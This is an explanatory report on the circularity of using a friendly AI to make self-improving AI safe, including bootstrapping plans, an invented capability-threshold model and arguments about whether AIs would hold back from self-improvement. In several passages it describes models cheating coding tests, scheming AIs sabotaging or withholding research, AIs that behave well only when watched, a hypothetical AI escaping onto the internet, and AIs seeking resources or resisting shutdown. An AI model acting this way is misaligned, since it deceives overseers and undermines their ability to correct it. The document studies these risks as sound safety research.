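# The chicken-and-egg problem of using a friendly AI to make self-improving AI safe

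## What the problem is and the terms it uses

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good described an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far outdo even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, it could design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

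That proviso contains both a proposal for making very capable AI safe and the problem with it. People could ask a machine far cleverer than they are how to control it, instead of working that out themselves. But they can rely on the answer only if the machine is already docile. A machine with other goals could give advice that sounds right but leaves it free to pursue them, and people who needed the advice would be badly placed to notice. Its builders therefore have to make it docile first, without the help they wanted from it. The machine only has to be docile "enough", though, and it might be safe to consult on one technical matter long before it is safe to leave in charge of a power grid. Much of the later literature is about how large the gap is between the two.

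Good had proposed similar conditions before. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), a research report for IBM, Good wrote that machines designing better machines might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give them "the aim of serving human beings". In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), Good imagined people educating a machine, teaching it how it was built and asking it to design a larger and more economical one. Good thought such machines could make useful political and economic suggestions if they were properly "motivated", but didn't explain in any of these passages how to give a machine the right motives. Good still favoured building such a machine. The 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. In it, Good estimated that the machine would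 be worth perhaps a million times as much as the economist J. M. Keynes, though "the sign is uncertain".

Writers who quote the 1965 sentence often leave out the proviso, as a book extract on Gizmodo points out. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI safety, ends the quotation at "need ever make" in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, and Good's own conclusions repeat the "last invention" line without the proviso. The proviso makes this forecast about technology depend on somebody first solving a safety problem.

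### Friendly AI, the control problem and alignment

A friendly AI is an AI that reliably acts for the good of people as its makers intend. It is the older term for what most researchers now call an aligned AI. Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), applied it to "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. In one of the book's examples, drivers on a planet quarrel over which side of the road to use. Both groups want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A perfectly friendly traffic controller sends the cars to whichever side really is safer, even if one of its programmers had backed the other. The definition concerns behaviour, whatever mechanism produces it, and Yudkowsky meant it to hold for systems far above human ability as well as for modest ones. An AI that behaves well under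 observation and badly otherwise is not friendly, even if its record looks clean, because it does not act well reliably.

The control problem is how to get an AI that is much more capable than people to do what its makers intend. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, compares it to a familiar problem in economics. A sponsor who hires an employee has to get the employee to carry out the sponsor's wishes, as a developer does with an AI. Contracts, audits and the threat of dismissal work tolerably well on employees, partly because employees are not vastly more capable than the people who hire them.

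*Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives "control problem" a narrow sense, how people can stay in control of an AI once it is superintelligent, and a wider one, how to make sure that the AI turns out to be good from a human point of view. More recently, "AI control" has also become the name of a line of research on monitoring and restricting an AI so that it cannot do serious harm even if its aims are bad. In this report, "control problem" has its older, broad meaning, which covers both what an AI aims at and what it is able to do.

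Alignment means giving an AI the aims and conduct that its makers intend, and alignment research looks for ways to do this. King Midas is the stock example of failure. He wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, got his wish, and found that he did not want it. In a more current example, an engineer asks an AI to fix some code so that it passes its tests, and the AI finds a way to cheat the tests. The engineer wanted working code or, if the task was impossible, an honest report saying so. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by the AI company Anthropic that its model Claude Opus 4.7, by default, tries to cheat in this way 45% of the time when the coding task is impossible.

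### Self-improvement, seeds and successors

In recursive self-improvement, the current name for the process Good described, an AI designs a better AI, which then designs a better one, and so on. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, argue that this may begin once people build an AI as skilled as they are at designing AI systems. From then on, each improvement also improves the system that makes the next one. For example, if an AI finds a cheaper way to train models, its makers can use the savings to train a stronger model, which finds the next saving sooner.

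An AI that builds another AI has not necessarily started recursive self-improvement. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) describes asking an AI, as an ordinary user, to train as large a language model from scratch as it could. The AI did so from a single prompt and then looked for improvements when asked, but the new model was much weaker than its builder and could not have continued the series. It is also somewhat unclear how much people can still do before the term stops applying. Conitzer reports that a working group on the subject, at an event in October 2026, soon found that it had to be clearer about what it meant. People might, for example, supply the hardware or approve each step while the AI does everything else. Conitzer worries that people who approve each step may lose track of what they are approving and let the process continue because the AI argues that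 it is safe. They would then depend on the AI's good faith, much as Good's machine-builders do.

The seed AI is the first system in such a series, the one that people build. Yudkowsky, who claimed on a mailing list in 1999 to have invented the term, defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. That definition is somewhat dated, because a present-day system's abilities depend mostly on numerical values it acquires in training. An AI improving on itself would probably train a new model as well as edit a program. A seed AI today would be the first model able to run the development of the next one.

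A successor is the next system in the series, either a changed copy of the old system or a newly trained model. Good allows for both. He mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job, and replies that the machine could gradually improve itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment. Bowkis and colleagues number the generations. Copies of Agent N work with human researchers to look for ways to align Agent N+1, which then joins the workforce that does the same for Agent N+2.

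Roman Yampolskiy's *On Controllability of AI* (2020) collects many writers' definitions of the control problem, including one in which an AI faces the problem when it switches on a more powerful AI. The first AI is then in the same position as its human makers were, and has as much reason to be careful about what it builds.

"Human-level" means about as good as the best human researchers at AI and alignment research. An AI at this level may be better or worse at other things, and the systems of 2026 are very uneven. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes a test in which an AI has to speed up the code that trains a small model. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast, while Claude Mythos Preview, one of the company's models, averaged a speed-up of about fifty-two times. But the company also finds large gaps in Claude's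 judgement about which goals to choose. Such a system is superhuman at one part of a researcher's job but still below human level at the whole job.

### Why have an AI do the work

Some people are trying to solve the control problem without such help, but by a rough count only about six hundred people worked full-time on technical AI safety in 2025. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, an essay more hopeful than most about automated research, offers as a comparison 10,000 emulations of the most competent and trustworthy researchers, running at ten times human speed. They would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year. If research could be divided perfectly among them, they would finish a year's work by those six hundred people in a little over two days.

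Research can't be divided perfectly among workers, and an experiment that needs a week of computing still needs it however fast the researcher thinks. Even after allowing generously for these limits, AI would add more research labour than any hiring programme could. The bigger problem with the comparison is the word "trustworthy". It describes researchers whose motives nobody has to worry about, and the builders of an AI researcher would have to make it trustworthy in that sense.

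The systems that people want to make safe may also become far more capable than people. Muehlhauser and Bostrom compare human intelligence to "a small basecamp on a vast mountain side", and doubt that people could rely on confining a far more intelligent AI, because they would have to outwit it. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that a method for aligning superintelligence may rest on arguments that people cannot follow. If so, people may be unable to find the method without help, and would have trouble telling whether an AI had found it.

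Joe Carlsmith's essay *AI for AI safety* uses its title to name any strategy that relies centrally on future AI labour to get better at the alignment problem, without assuming that people must first make radical progress on their own. Automated alignment research is probably the most prominent example. Someone who is gloomy about human progress on alignment can still see a way forward in such strategies, but people still have to make some progress at the start, since they must produce AI workers whose results they can use.

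For most of the time since 1965, the problem concerned hypothetical machines. It has become practical because laboratories have begun to hand over AI development to AI systems. Anthropic says it delegates a growing share of this work to AI systems, which wrote more than 80% of the code it merged as of May 2026. It says the trend, taken far enough, points to a system able to develop its own successor. Safety research is moving in the same direction. Bowkis and colleagues at the AI Security Institute call automating alignment research a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. In the plan they examine, which is related to one Jan Leike set out in 2022, people first build agents that can do experimental alignment work and confirm that these agents are not scheming, meaning covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective. The agents then help gather evidence that each new generation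 is safe, and take over the main responsibility once they outperform people at every relevant task. Early versions of such agents exist. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents that search the literature, propose a remedy for a known fault in a model, train the model accordingly and try again. The agents' best methods could outperform one-shot ideas from 28 experienced human researchers on faults for which tests of success already existed.

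Conitzer thinks getting some help of this kind is a good idea, but writes that fully automating alignment research "seems a contradiction in terms". Creating the AI that will do all the remaining alignment research is itself alignment work. It would be the last such work that people do, and they would have to do it well. This objection applies Good's proviso to a plan that companies may carry out.

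Whether the plan can work depends on three questions, and the answer to each affects the next. The first is whether the plan is circular. If people can't rely on an AI's help until it is friendly, they may need the whole solution before the help arrives, and then the help adds nothing. The second is whether the problem gets easier if it covers only AI that improves itself. A friendly AI of that kind would have to make its own next successor safe, which may be a much smaller task than solving the control problem for every machine anyone could build. *The AI AI safety problem* (2020) argues along these lines that the core problem left for people is the first control problem, at about human-level intelligence. The third question is whether people can solve that problem, by building a first system that deserves their trust and finding good enough grounds to believe they have built it.

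## Why the plan is circular, and what would break the circle

The charge that the plan is circular rests on a short argument:

1. An AI that can solve the control problem must be very capable, since people have tried and have not solved it.
2. A very capable AI is safe to use only if it is friendly.
3. To make a very capable AI friendly, somebody needs a solution to the control problem.
4. Therefore nobody can safely use an AI to solve the control problem until somebody has already solved it.

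The conclusion follows only if "the control problem" means the same thing every time. People want to hand over the problem of making a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at almost everything, do what its makers intend. They first have to solve the same problem for the AI that will do the research, which may be a good deal weaker. If that AI is just as hard to make safe as a superintelligence, using it saves no work. If it is easier, the argument implies only that people must do some alignment research before they get help with the rest.

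### Which premise each way out denies

Under plans for a human-level researcher, the AI doesn't have to be very capable. According to Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* (2026), a team at OpenAI set out in 2023 to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher". The team has since collapsed, but Jan Leike, who co-led it and now works at Anthropic, still considers this target "much easier" than aligning AI that is smarter than people. A human-level AI would get ahead of its makers by working faster and in greater numbers, without needing insights beyond their reach. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes a similar plan, which is to build AIs that can replace people and deserve trust however much power they hold, and then direct them to the remaining challenges.

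Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think the helper would have to be very capable. In the book's online notes, quoted in *IABIED Paradigm Confusion and Overconfidence*, they write that direct attempts at the problem tend to require a much better understanding of intelligence, and that scientists have made little progress towards that understanding in seventy years. An AI that could reach it would be "smart enough to be dangerous, strategic, and deceptive". The slow progress is some evidence that the research needs more than human ability. But progress could also have been slow because there were too few researchers, or too few capable AI systems to study.

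Another possible way to break the circle is to use a very capable AI that isn't friendly, restricted so tightly that it can do research but no serious damage. *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot", a range of ability in which AI systems could do a great deal for safety but could not disempower humanity, given the precautions people had taken. Better precautions would widen the range. The essay leaves open whether the range exists, since AI systems might become able to disempower humanity before they become really useful. They might also pass through the range too quickly for anyone to benefit. A restricted AI might also hold back its best work or sabotage it. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith finds the prospect of getting top-level research out of scheming AI systems "quite scary", partly because people would probably need very good ways of judging the research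 itself.

Proponents of bootstrapping think people can make the helper friendly without solving the whole control problem. A method that would fail on a superintelligence might still work on a weak AI, which could then help find a better method. Critics suspect that this takes the difficult part for granted. Leahy and colleagues (2024), quoted in *AI for AI safety*, call it an "ordering error". They argue that people must achieve alignment before they can use AI safely and effectively, and that in stories of step-by-step progress, alignment "gets implicitly solved" along the way without anyone proposing how.

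All these replies assume that the control problem has a solution. Roman Yampolskiy, in *On Controllability of AI*, argues that it has none, and that people can at best hope for safer AI. If he is right, the plan would fail even with a perfectly friendly helper, because there would be no solution to find. Carlsmith points out that if neither human nor AI researchers can make superintelligence safe, automated research might still produce evidence of this, which would be a reason not to build it.

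### The ability needed to make a system safe

Whether the plan is circular depends on how able a system's makers must be, compared with the system itself, to make it safe. Let A(c), the required capability, be the lowest ability at which a researcher, human or machine, can work out how to make a system of ability c safe. Let h be the ability of the best human researchers, and s the ability of the superintelligence people want to build. If A(s) is no higher than h, people can solve the problem themselves, and an AI would only save them time. If A(s) is higher than h, they need a helper of ability A(s), and making that helper safe requires a researcher of ability A(A(s)).

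The plan is circular if A(c) is at least as high as c for every system more able than people. Making each helper safe would then require another helper at least as able, so the required ability would never fall to h, the human level. If A(c) is lower than c, the required ability falls with each step back from the superintelligence. Once it reaches h, people can make the first system safe, and each system can then help make the next one safe.

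The series does have to reach all the way down to h, though. Suppose a more capable system is never easier to make safe than a less capable one. Then a single level c above h where A(c) is at least c would block the whole series, because nothing below that level could make anything at or above it safe. Such a barrier might exist at the point where an AI can fool every test a less able researcher could devise.

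The three premises therefore show only that each helper needs an earlier source of safety. Showing that the search for a starting point must fail requires the further claim that A(c) is not below c at one or more levels above h. Nobody has measured A(c), and treating ability as a single number is a simplification. Whether an AI can help depends largely on its research skill, while the difficulty of making it safe depends more on skills such as deception and long-term planning. An AI that was strong at research but weak at deception would be useful before it was very dangerous.

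A(c) also applies to an AI that is considering building a better one. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2026) argues that the familiar reasons for people to fear more capable systems apply equally to an AI, even when the more capable system would be an improved version of itself. Salib allows that some AI systems might solve the alignment problem and then improve themselves without risk. These would be the systems whose ability is at least A(c) for their intended successor.

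### McAleese's starter motor

*Could We Automate AI Alignment Research?* (McAleese, 2023) describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which people have to solve some version of alignment before they can safely create an automated alignment researcher, but might need that researcher to solve alignment. McAleese thinks it would be a mistake to dismiss OpenAI's plan on these grounds, because engineers quite often get round problems of this form.

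An internal combustion engine runs only if its pistons are already moving, because the pistons compress the fuel and air so that they can ignite, and the burning fuel moves the pistons. An electric starter motor turns the engine for a few seconds until combustion takes over. A compiler translates source code into machine code, and programmers face a similar problem when they write one in the same language it translates. They write a first compiler in another language, use it to compile the new one, and then use the new one to compile later versions.

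McAleese's starter motor is an alignment method that people already have. One candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate an AI's outputs and the AI is trained to produce more of the kind they rate highly. Another is recursive reward modelling, in which AI models help people to do the rating. People use one of these methods to align a weak automated researcher, which proposes a better method. They apply the better method, make the researcher more capable, and repeat. At first people make most of the progress themselves, but they shift towards supervising the AI as it improves. McAleese doubts that either method would work on a superintelligence, but the starting method only has to work on the first, weak researcher.

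The engine example shows that two things can depend on each other and both still be achievable, but it can't show that a suitable starter exists in this case. A starter motor is useful because turning an engine over for a few seconds takes far less power than driving a car. If starting an engine took a second engine of the same size, the starter would be no help.

McAleese similarly says that, for the plan to work, aligning the automated researcher must be easier than aligning a superintelligence. Otherwise the researcher's builders would replace a hard problem with an equally hard one, and they might even be worse off, since they would then have two AI systems to align.

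Logic alone gets part of the way to meeting this condition. Carlsmith uses Leike's term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that can safely do every kind of thinking in alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. An aligned superintelligence would qualify, so the easiest way to build an alignment MVP can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence. But the two could be equally hard, and the plan needs the MVP to be easier. Carlsmith thinks it is, because superintelligence would bring problems of its own, but grants that someone could reasonably believe almost all the difficulty lies in building the MVP. Even an MVP that was easier to build would not be enough if it added little to the work of aligning superintelligence.

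### Why the researcher might be easier to align, and why it might not

McAleese expects a difference mainly because the researcher could be less capable. An AI probably becomes harder to align as its abilities grow, so it makes sense to use the weakest system that can do the job. That system might be below human level in general but excel at mathematics or finding bugs, with people judging and guiding its work. Or its makers could keep it at human level and run many copies.

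In 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model and OpenAI had got little useful alignment work out of it, McAleese guessed that the weaker kind of helper, AI below human level, might double researchers' productivity but would not do much more. In experiments since then, agents have outdone one-shot ideas from experienced researchers on faults where success is easy to test, which weakens this doubt for that kind of work. McAleese's other reason for doubt still stands. Alignment research draws on philosophy and economics as well as mathematics and machine learning, and McAleese thinks the whole job probably takes a fully general intelligence, even if many parts of it do not, though many AI researchers once wrongly believed the same about chess.

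If the job does take general intelligence, it may also take the kinds of thinking that make an AI dangerous. An AI that can plan research over months and knows a lot about how its makers train and test AI systems is better able to deceive them. In that case people could not separate the useful abilities from the dangerous ones, and a more useful helper would have to be more capable.

Running many copies raises a different problem. One commenter on McAleese's essay objects that people who need a single human-level researcher can hire one. The plan needs thousands working at high speed, and people could know that each one is harmless and still know little about what the whole group might pursue. McAleese replies that extra copies get more work done without doing much better work, and considers GPT-4 more capable and more dangerous than ten copies of GPT-3, an earlier model. That reply is fair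 about insight but weaker on safety, because thousands of fast copies could search the world's public code for security holes in a way that no single copy could. The c in A(c) therefore has to be the ability of the whole workforce, which may be well above that of one member.

McAleese also expects the researcher's goal to be easier to specify. "Make progress on alignment" is narrower than "make humanity flourish", and people can check the results more easily. The AI would have to satisfy only a small team, whereas a superintelligence in charge of the world would have to serve everyone. But McAleese acknowledges that solving alignment may involve hard philosophical questions, which would make it about as vague a goal as making people happy. An AI that cared only about solving alignment could also have reason to acquire resources, resist shutdown and improve itself, since all of these would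 help it succeed.

On balance, McAleese believes that aligning the AI researcher is probably "somewhat easier", but that the answer depends on how much work people want from it. A modest speed-up needs only a modest system, while doing thousands of years of research in a short time would need a much riskier one. In the discussion under the essay, the disagreement is about how quickly new alignment problems appear as AI becomes more capable. If they appear slowly, each system has a good chance of coping with the next. If deception and self-preservation set in quickly, research can keep up only if people limit how fast capabilities grow. Because the AI researchers are also becoming more capable, a rapid increase in difficulty makes the plan circular only if it exceeds their improvement.

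### Conitzer's last step

Conitzer sees a contradiction in fully automating alignment research. Suppose people start recursive self-improvement with an automated alignment researcher in charge of safety, and take no further part. The combined system then either is aligned with humanity or isn't, and creating it was the last alignment work that people did. Conitzer allows one possible exception, which is that people would in a sense still be contributing if the automated researcher could consult faithful simulations of them. Nobody can build such simulations at present. A less faithful simulation would rely on a learned model of people, which is the sort of thing the builders would have been trying to get right when they aligned the AI.

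This is a good description of full automation, but it doesn't make the plan contradictory. Someone who leaves money in trust makes a last decision by choosing the trustee, but doesn't have to foresee every investment the trustee will make. Similarly, the last piece of alignment work doesn't have to contain all the rest. The plan would be circular only if making the automated researcher safe required everything the researcher was supposed to discover, and Conitzer's argument gives no separate reason to believe that it does.

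The choice between "aligned" and "not aligned" also leaves open how good the first system has to be. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (February 2026) considers AI systems that do virtually all the work of developing their successors and managing the risks. The hope is that these systems would improve their own alignment and judgement as they went, so people could start with one that was good enough but imperfect. Redwood Research calls the range of good-enough starting points a "Basin of Good Deference". Conitzer could accept this and count any system inside the basin as aligned, but "aligned" would then require less than perfection, and how much less is unclear. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists, is much less sure how easy it is to reach, and expects that people would have to do "a pretty decent job" at the start.

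In many versions of the plan, people stay involved at first. In the version Bowkis and colleagues examine, agents take over gradually, and each new generation gets a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe. Earlier agents would therefore have helped people make their last contribution, provided people could trust that help. Carlsmith adds that having an alignment MVP doesn't commit anyone to a hand-over. People could let the research run, evaluate results as they arrived, and step in only when they found a problem.

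Conitzer says the process may become too fast or too complicated for people to judge, even if the AI tries to help them. Their real alignment work would then have ended earlier than they thought, when they stopped understanding what they were approving.

The objection does not refute the plan, but it shows that the plan depends on the first system that people no longer effectively supervise, and on the work that led up to it. Redwood Research likewise tentatively puts the chance that the AI systems would manage the risks at over 90% given a good start and perhaps a month of lead time, but considers a rushed handover hugely risky. Carlsmith suspects that much of the resistance to automated alignment research comes from the same concern. The older picture of a seed AI that stays friendly as it improves itself already has an AI doing alignment research, but many critics doubt that people will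 have aligned the first system well enough before they start relying on it.

Conitzer doubts the plan partly because people don't know what self-improvement would produce. The result could be a stronger version of present-day AI, machines that run factories and build new ones, or something whose thinking people could not follow at all, and it is hard to prepare a system for possibilities that its makers barely understand. Over the past two years, leading models have also failed in ways that Conitzer isn't sure anyone clearly foresaw, which suggests that people learn a good deal by staying involved. Conitzer calls relying on automated alignment alone a "Hail Mary", though better than nothing if companies are going to start self-improvement anyway.

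Those surprises also count slightly in the plan's favour, because they came from systems too weak for their failures to be final. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but says they can still learn from experiments and failures before it. The last step would still be the first attempt with stakes that high, even if others came before it. *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* objects that bootstrapping relies on untried methods to solve a problem of unknown difficulty, with everyone's lives at risk if it fails. Learning that alignment is easy would remove only the worry about difficulty.

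It would help if people could tell when a system was good enough to start with. In 2026, Transformer asked alignment researchers how they would decide whether an AI was ready to do safety research independently. They knew of no public benchmark for this and no agreement on what "good enough" would mean.

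## How the bar drops when the AI only has to make its own successors safe

How good the first system has to be depends on its job. An AI that improves itself has a smaller job than solving the whole control problem, because it only has to make its next successor safe, and it can influence that successor's design.

### Fewer systems and smaller steps

The task is easier partly because it covers fewer systems. If the main danger is recursive self-improvement, people only have to make safe the AI that improves itself, not every AI. Every later system in the series descends from that seed AI, so people can influence all of them by getting the seed right.

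Each system in the series also has to make only the next one safe, and the next one may be just slightly more capable. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suspects that it is easier to prove a slightly modified program safe again than to prove a completely new one safe. When the change is small, the maker also knows where to look for problems. Small steps help less when the successor is a newly trained model, as it usually would be today, because retraining can change a system's behaviour in unintended ways.

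*The AI AI safety problem* combines these points in an argument by induction. A system counts as safe only if it behaves well and will not switch on a successor without good grounds for thinking that the successor is safe in the same sense. If the seed is safe, so is each later system, provided that the grounds really are good and that reliability does not decline between generations. People therefore never have to guarantee the safety of a superintelligence themselves. If one system can't work out how to make the next one safe, it stops, and people still have the last safe system.

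Under this definition, a seed needs more than good intentions. If it cared about people but overrated its own safety research, it would go ahead when it should have stopped. It also needs to be willing to disappoint makers who want a better model.

If self-improvement can begin once an AI matches people at designing AI, as Muehlhauser and Bostrom argue, the seed needs to be only about human-level. The best human researchers then only have to be able to make a system about as capable as themselves safe, which requires A(h) to be no higher than h. Making a superintelligence safe themselves would take an ability of A(s).

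### A chain with invented numbers

An example shows how much depends on A(c), the ability needed to make a system of ability c safe. Suppose the best human researchers have an ability of h = 100 and a superintelligence has 1,000. No such scale exists, and the three formulas below are simple guesses.

Suppose first that A(c) = 0.9c, so that a maker needs nine-tenths of the ability of the system it is making safe. People can then make a system with an ability of 111 safe. That system can make one of 123 safe, which can make one of 137 safe. Each system is about 11% more capable than its maker, and the 22nd has an ability above 1,000. People could not have made the 22nd system safe directly, since that takes an ability of more than 900.

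Now suppose that A(c) = c²/125, so that the required ability grows faster than the system's own. People can make a system of ability 112 safe. That system can make one of 118 safe, which can then make one of 122 safe. The steps keep shrinking, and the series never gets past 125, where making a system safe takes exactly as much ability as the system has.

Finally, suppose that A(c) = 1.1c, so that a maker has to be more able than the system it makes safe. People could then make systems safe only up to a level of 91. Making a human-level system safe would take researchers with an ability of 110. A level-91 system could not replace them, because on its own it could only make a level-83 system safe, but it might still be useful as an assistant. Yampolskiy points out that mixed teams of people and AI have done very well at chess and theorem proving. If people and their safe, weaker systems together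 worked at a level of 110, they could make a human-level system safe.

The table gives the most capable system that each maker in turn can make safe, starting with people at 100.

| System in the series | A(c) = 0.9c | A(c) = c²/125 | A(c) = 1.1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 111 | 112 | 91 |
| 2nd | 123 | 118 | 83 |
| 3rd | 137 | 122 | 75 |
| 10th | 287 | just under 125 | 39 |
| 22nd | 1,015 | just under 125 | 12 |

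The series that stalls starts out slightly better than the one that reaches superintelligence, so people who had just made their first system safe could not tell from that success which series they were in. Later steps would give them more evidence, because the steps grow from 11 points to 12 and then 14 in the series that reaches superintelligence, but shrink from 12 to 6 and then 3 in the one that stalls.

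### What would decide between the cases

The philosopher David Chalmers, as summarised by Yampolskiy, makes a similar argument about ability alone. If each AI can produce a slightly more capable one, enough generations will lead to superintelligence. Chalmers assumes that the capacity to design the next AI increases proportionately with intelligence. For a series of safe systems, the capacity to make the next AI safe must also increase proportionately with intelligence, and the formula A(c) = 0.9c includes this assumption.

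The bar could drop if alignment problems stay much the same as systems improve. A method for finding hidden goals inside a model might work on a larger model with more computing power, and more capable researchers would be better at applying it. It would also help if judging a successor took less ability than designing it, just as checking a proof is usually easier than finding one.

The series would stall if more capable systems failed in new ways faster than their makers learned to prevent those failures. Yampolskiy describes one way this might happen. Just as a squirrel can't understand how a squirrel's brain works, a system might need more intelligence to understand itself as it grew more complex. An AI that could at first analyse itself completely could lose that ability as it improved. If its safety methods relied on such analysis, it could make only the next few systems safe.

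*Embedded Agency* (2019) gives another reason for doubt. A successor has to decide what to do in situations its maker can't understand, and it has to respect its maker's goals even though it can see that they are inconsistent. The maker can't test for good behaviour in situations it can't imagine. Making each successor only slightly better than its maker reduces this difficulty but doesn't remove it, because the successor will still understand slightly more.

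Carlsmith considers the stalled case in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The systems that people had made safe might have no adequate plan for making the next ones safe, so people would build more capable systems to look for one. They could continue until they reached or passed the limit of what they could make safe. In the example, people who passed the limit would have mistaken a series that stalls at 125 for one that reaches 1,000.

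The size of the steps developers can take also matters. Under A(c) = 0.9c, a maker can make a successor safe if it is up to 11% more capable than the maker itself. If the smallest worthwhile training run produced a 20% jump, the maker could not make the result safe, even though smaller steps would have led all the way to superintelligence. Developers might avoid this problem by training a model in stages and checking it at each stage, or by releasing its abilities gradually, though both would take extra time.

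People may be unable to make even a human-level system safe, and their record so far is not reassuring. Developers have not stopped leading models from cheating on coding tasks, even though these models are still below human level at the whole job of a researcher. But A(c) measures what researchers are able to work out, and companies release models under commercial pressure before anyone has worked everything out. The failures therefore show that people have not yet made such systems reliably safe, but are weaker evidence that they can't.

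### Building a successor and making it safe

Building a stronger successor and making it safe may require different levels of ability, and an AI might reach them at different times. Suppose building a system takes 0.8 times that system's ability, and making it safe takes 0.9 times. People at 100 could then build a system of 125 but could only make systems up to 111 safe. A seed AI of 111 could build a system of 139 but could only make systems up to 123 safe. At every step, the maker would have to choose not to build the most capable successor it could.

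Salib gives a reason to expect researchers to learn how to build more capable AI before they learn how to make it safe. Aligned designs are apparently rare among the possible designs for capable AI, so researchers looking for one are likely to find many unaligned improvements on the way. This argument assumes that the same researcher does both the building and the safety work. If different people do them, safety could come first, just as an engineer can design good brakes without being able to design an engine.

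If the ability to build does come first, an AI that is about to improve itself faces its own control problem. *The AI AI safety problem* describes a hypothetical AI in a secret corporate laboratory in 2052, whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has talked its way onto the internet, read the published research and found several easy improvements to its code, such as adding standard methods for discarding unpromising lines of search to its reasoning engine. Then it notices that the changes might alter its values. It can't predict the behaviour of a more intelligent version of itself well enough to rule this out, and a version with other values might make fewer paperclips. It also knows that AI safety has failed at least once, because its makers failed to make it safe.

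*Embedded Agency* treats a person building an AI and an AI building a smarter successor as versions of one delegation problem, which it compares to a royal family having to find a worthy heir. An AI may have some advantages in this task, such as speed and perfect recall of the research literature. But if its aims differ from those of its human makers, it has the disadvantage of having to hide its safety research from them.

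A friendly seed would have no such secret. It would want a safe successor as much as people do, and it could work with them on the design, at least until the systems became too complicated for people to contribute. This is the most hopeful part of the 2020 essay's argument, but the essay also warns that nobody knows how hard the later problems are and that every step of the argument needs checking.

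### Whether an unfriendly AI would hold back

An unfriendly AI would have the same reason to be cautious about improving itself. If it held back, failing to build a friendly seed would be less disastrous, because people would face a misaligned system of roughly human ability and might have time to correct the mistake.

The economist Joshua Gans formalized this idea in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018). His model starts from a "jungle" economy, in which any agent can take everything that weaker agents own. An agent that switches on an AI has a control problem if the AI has different interests, is stronger than the agent, and wants more resources than the agent and all weaker agents hold combined. The agent then loses everything it has. This definition also covers an AI that switches on another AI.

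Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialised goals, and that only an AI that specialises in gaining power can gain it. A paperclip AI starts with no power of its own. If it switches on a power-seeking AI, that AI will put all its resources into becoming more powerful and return none, so the paperclip AI will make no paperclips. Without that AI, it will make at least some, so it never switches it on. It will employ research AIs, because in the model they gain no power and it can withhold resources from them. Gans concludes that the paperclip AI would remain powerless and have to get its materials through voluntary trade.

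The paperclip AI could try to avoid this problem by building a power-seeking AI whose goal was to hand over whatever it acquired. Gans replies that such an AI could never be certain its job was done. If there was any chance the paperclip AI would need it again, the power-seeking AI would have reason to keep running and gathering power, using resources the paperclip AI wanted for paperclips. A more serious objection is that an AI might improve itself without a separate agent and still keep its old goals. Gans accepts that the result would not hold in that case, and leaves open whether such an AI is possible.

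The assumption about specialists also fits current systems poorly. An AI that is good at research and programming is usually good at finding security holes too, so nobody can count on a research AI to be powerless. But the idea that an improved AI is a separate agent with its own interests fits fairly well, because developers now usually improve on a model by training a new one.

Salib considers Gans's assumptions highly debatable and reaches a similar conclusion without them. The usual argument that capable AI is dangerous to people relies on three claims: that intelligence can serve any goal, that nearly any goal gives an AI reason to seek power and protect itself, and that alignment is hard. The first two apply whether the maker is a human or an AI. The third can also apply to an AI maker, even if it can give its successor a copy of its own goal. If each AI earned credit only for the paperclips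 it made itself, the successor would be a more capable competitor.

Giving the AI and its successor the same measure of success might not give them the same goals, because training often leaves an AI with goals that differ from the ones its makers were rewarding. An AI trained to make paperclips might have come to care about collecting steel, while its successor might switch to aluminium because it is cheaper. To pass on its real goals, the AI would first have to read them from its own workings, which is one of the main unsolved problems in alignment for human researchers too.

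Salib argues that whether an AI would hold back from improving itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, understanding the danger of doing so, and aligning the result. An AI that could align its successors before it could improve itself would start improving itself as soon as it could. But that order is likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI, in which case people, who can already improve AI, would probably solve alignment soon. The most worrying possibility is a narrow system that is brilliant at improving AI but doesn't understand its own situation. Salib thinks the most likely order by far is understanding the danger, then improvement, then alignment, because most people can follow the arguments about AI risk, few can advance AI research, and nobody has solved alignment. AI progress would therefore level off at about human level, at least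 if the decision were up to the AI systems.

Events since then fit the predicted order quite well. Salib's example, GPT-4, could explain the arguments about risk but was not yet very good at machine-learning research. AI systems now do a substantial share of that research, and alignment remains unsolved. There is less sign of the reluctance. The AI in Conitzer's experiment began improving its small language model with apparent enthusiasm. This is weak evidence because the small model was no threat to the AI, but AI systems at the leading companies also help develop their own replacements.

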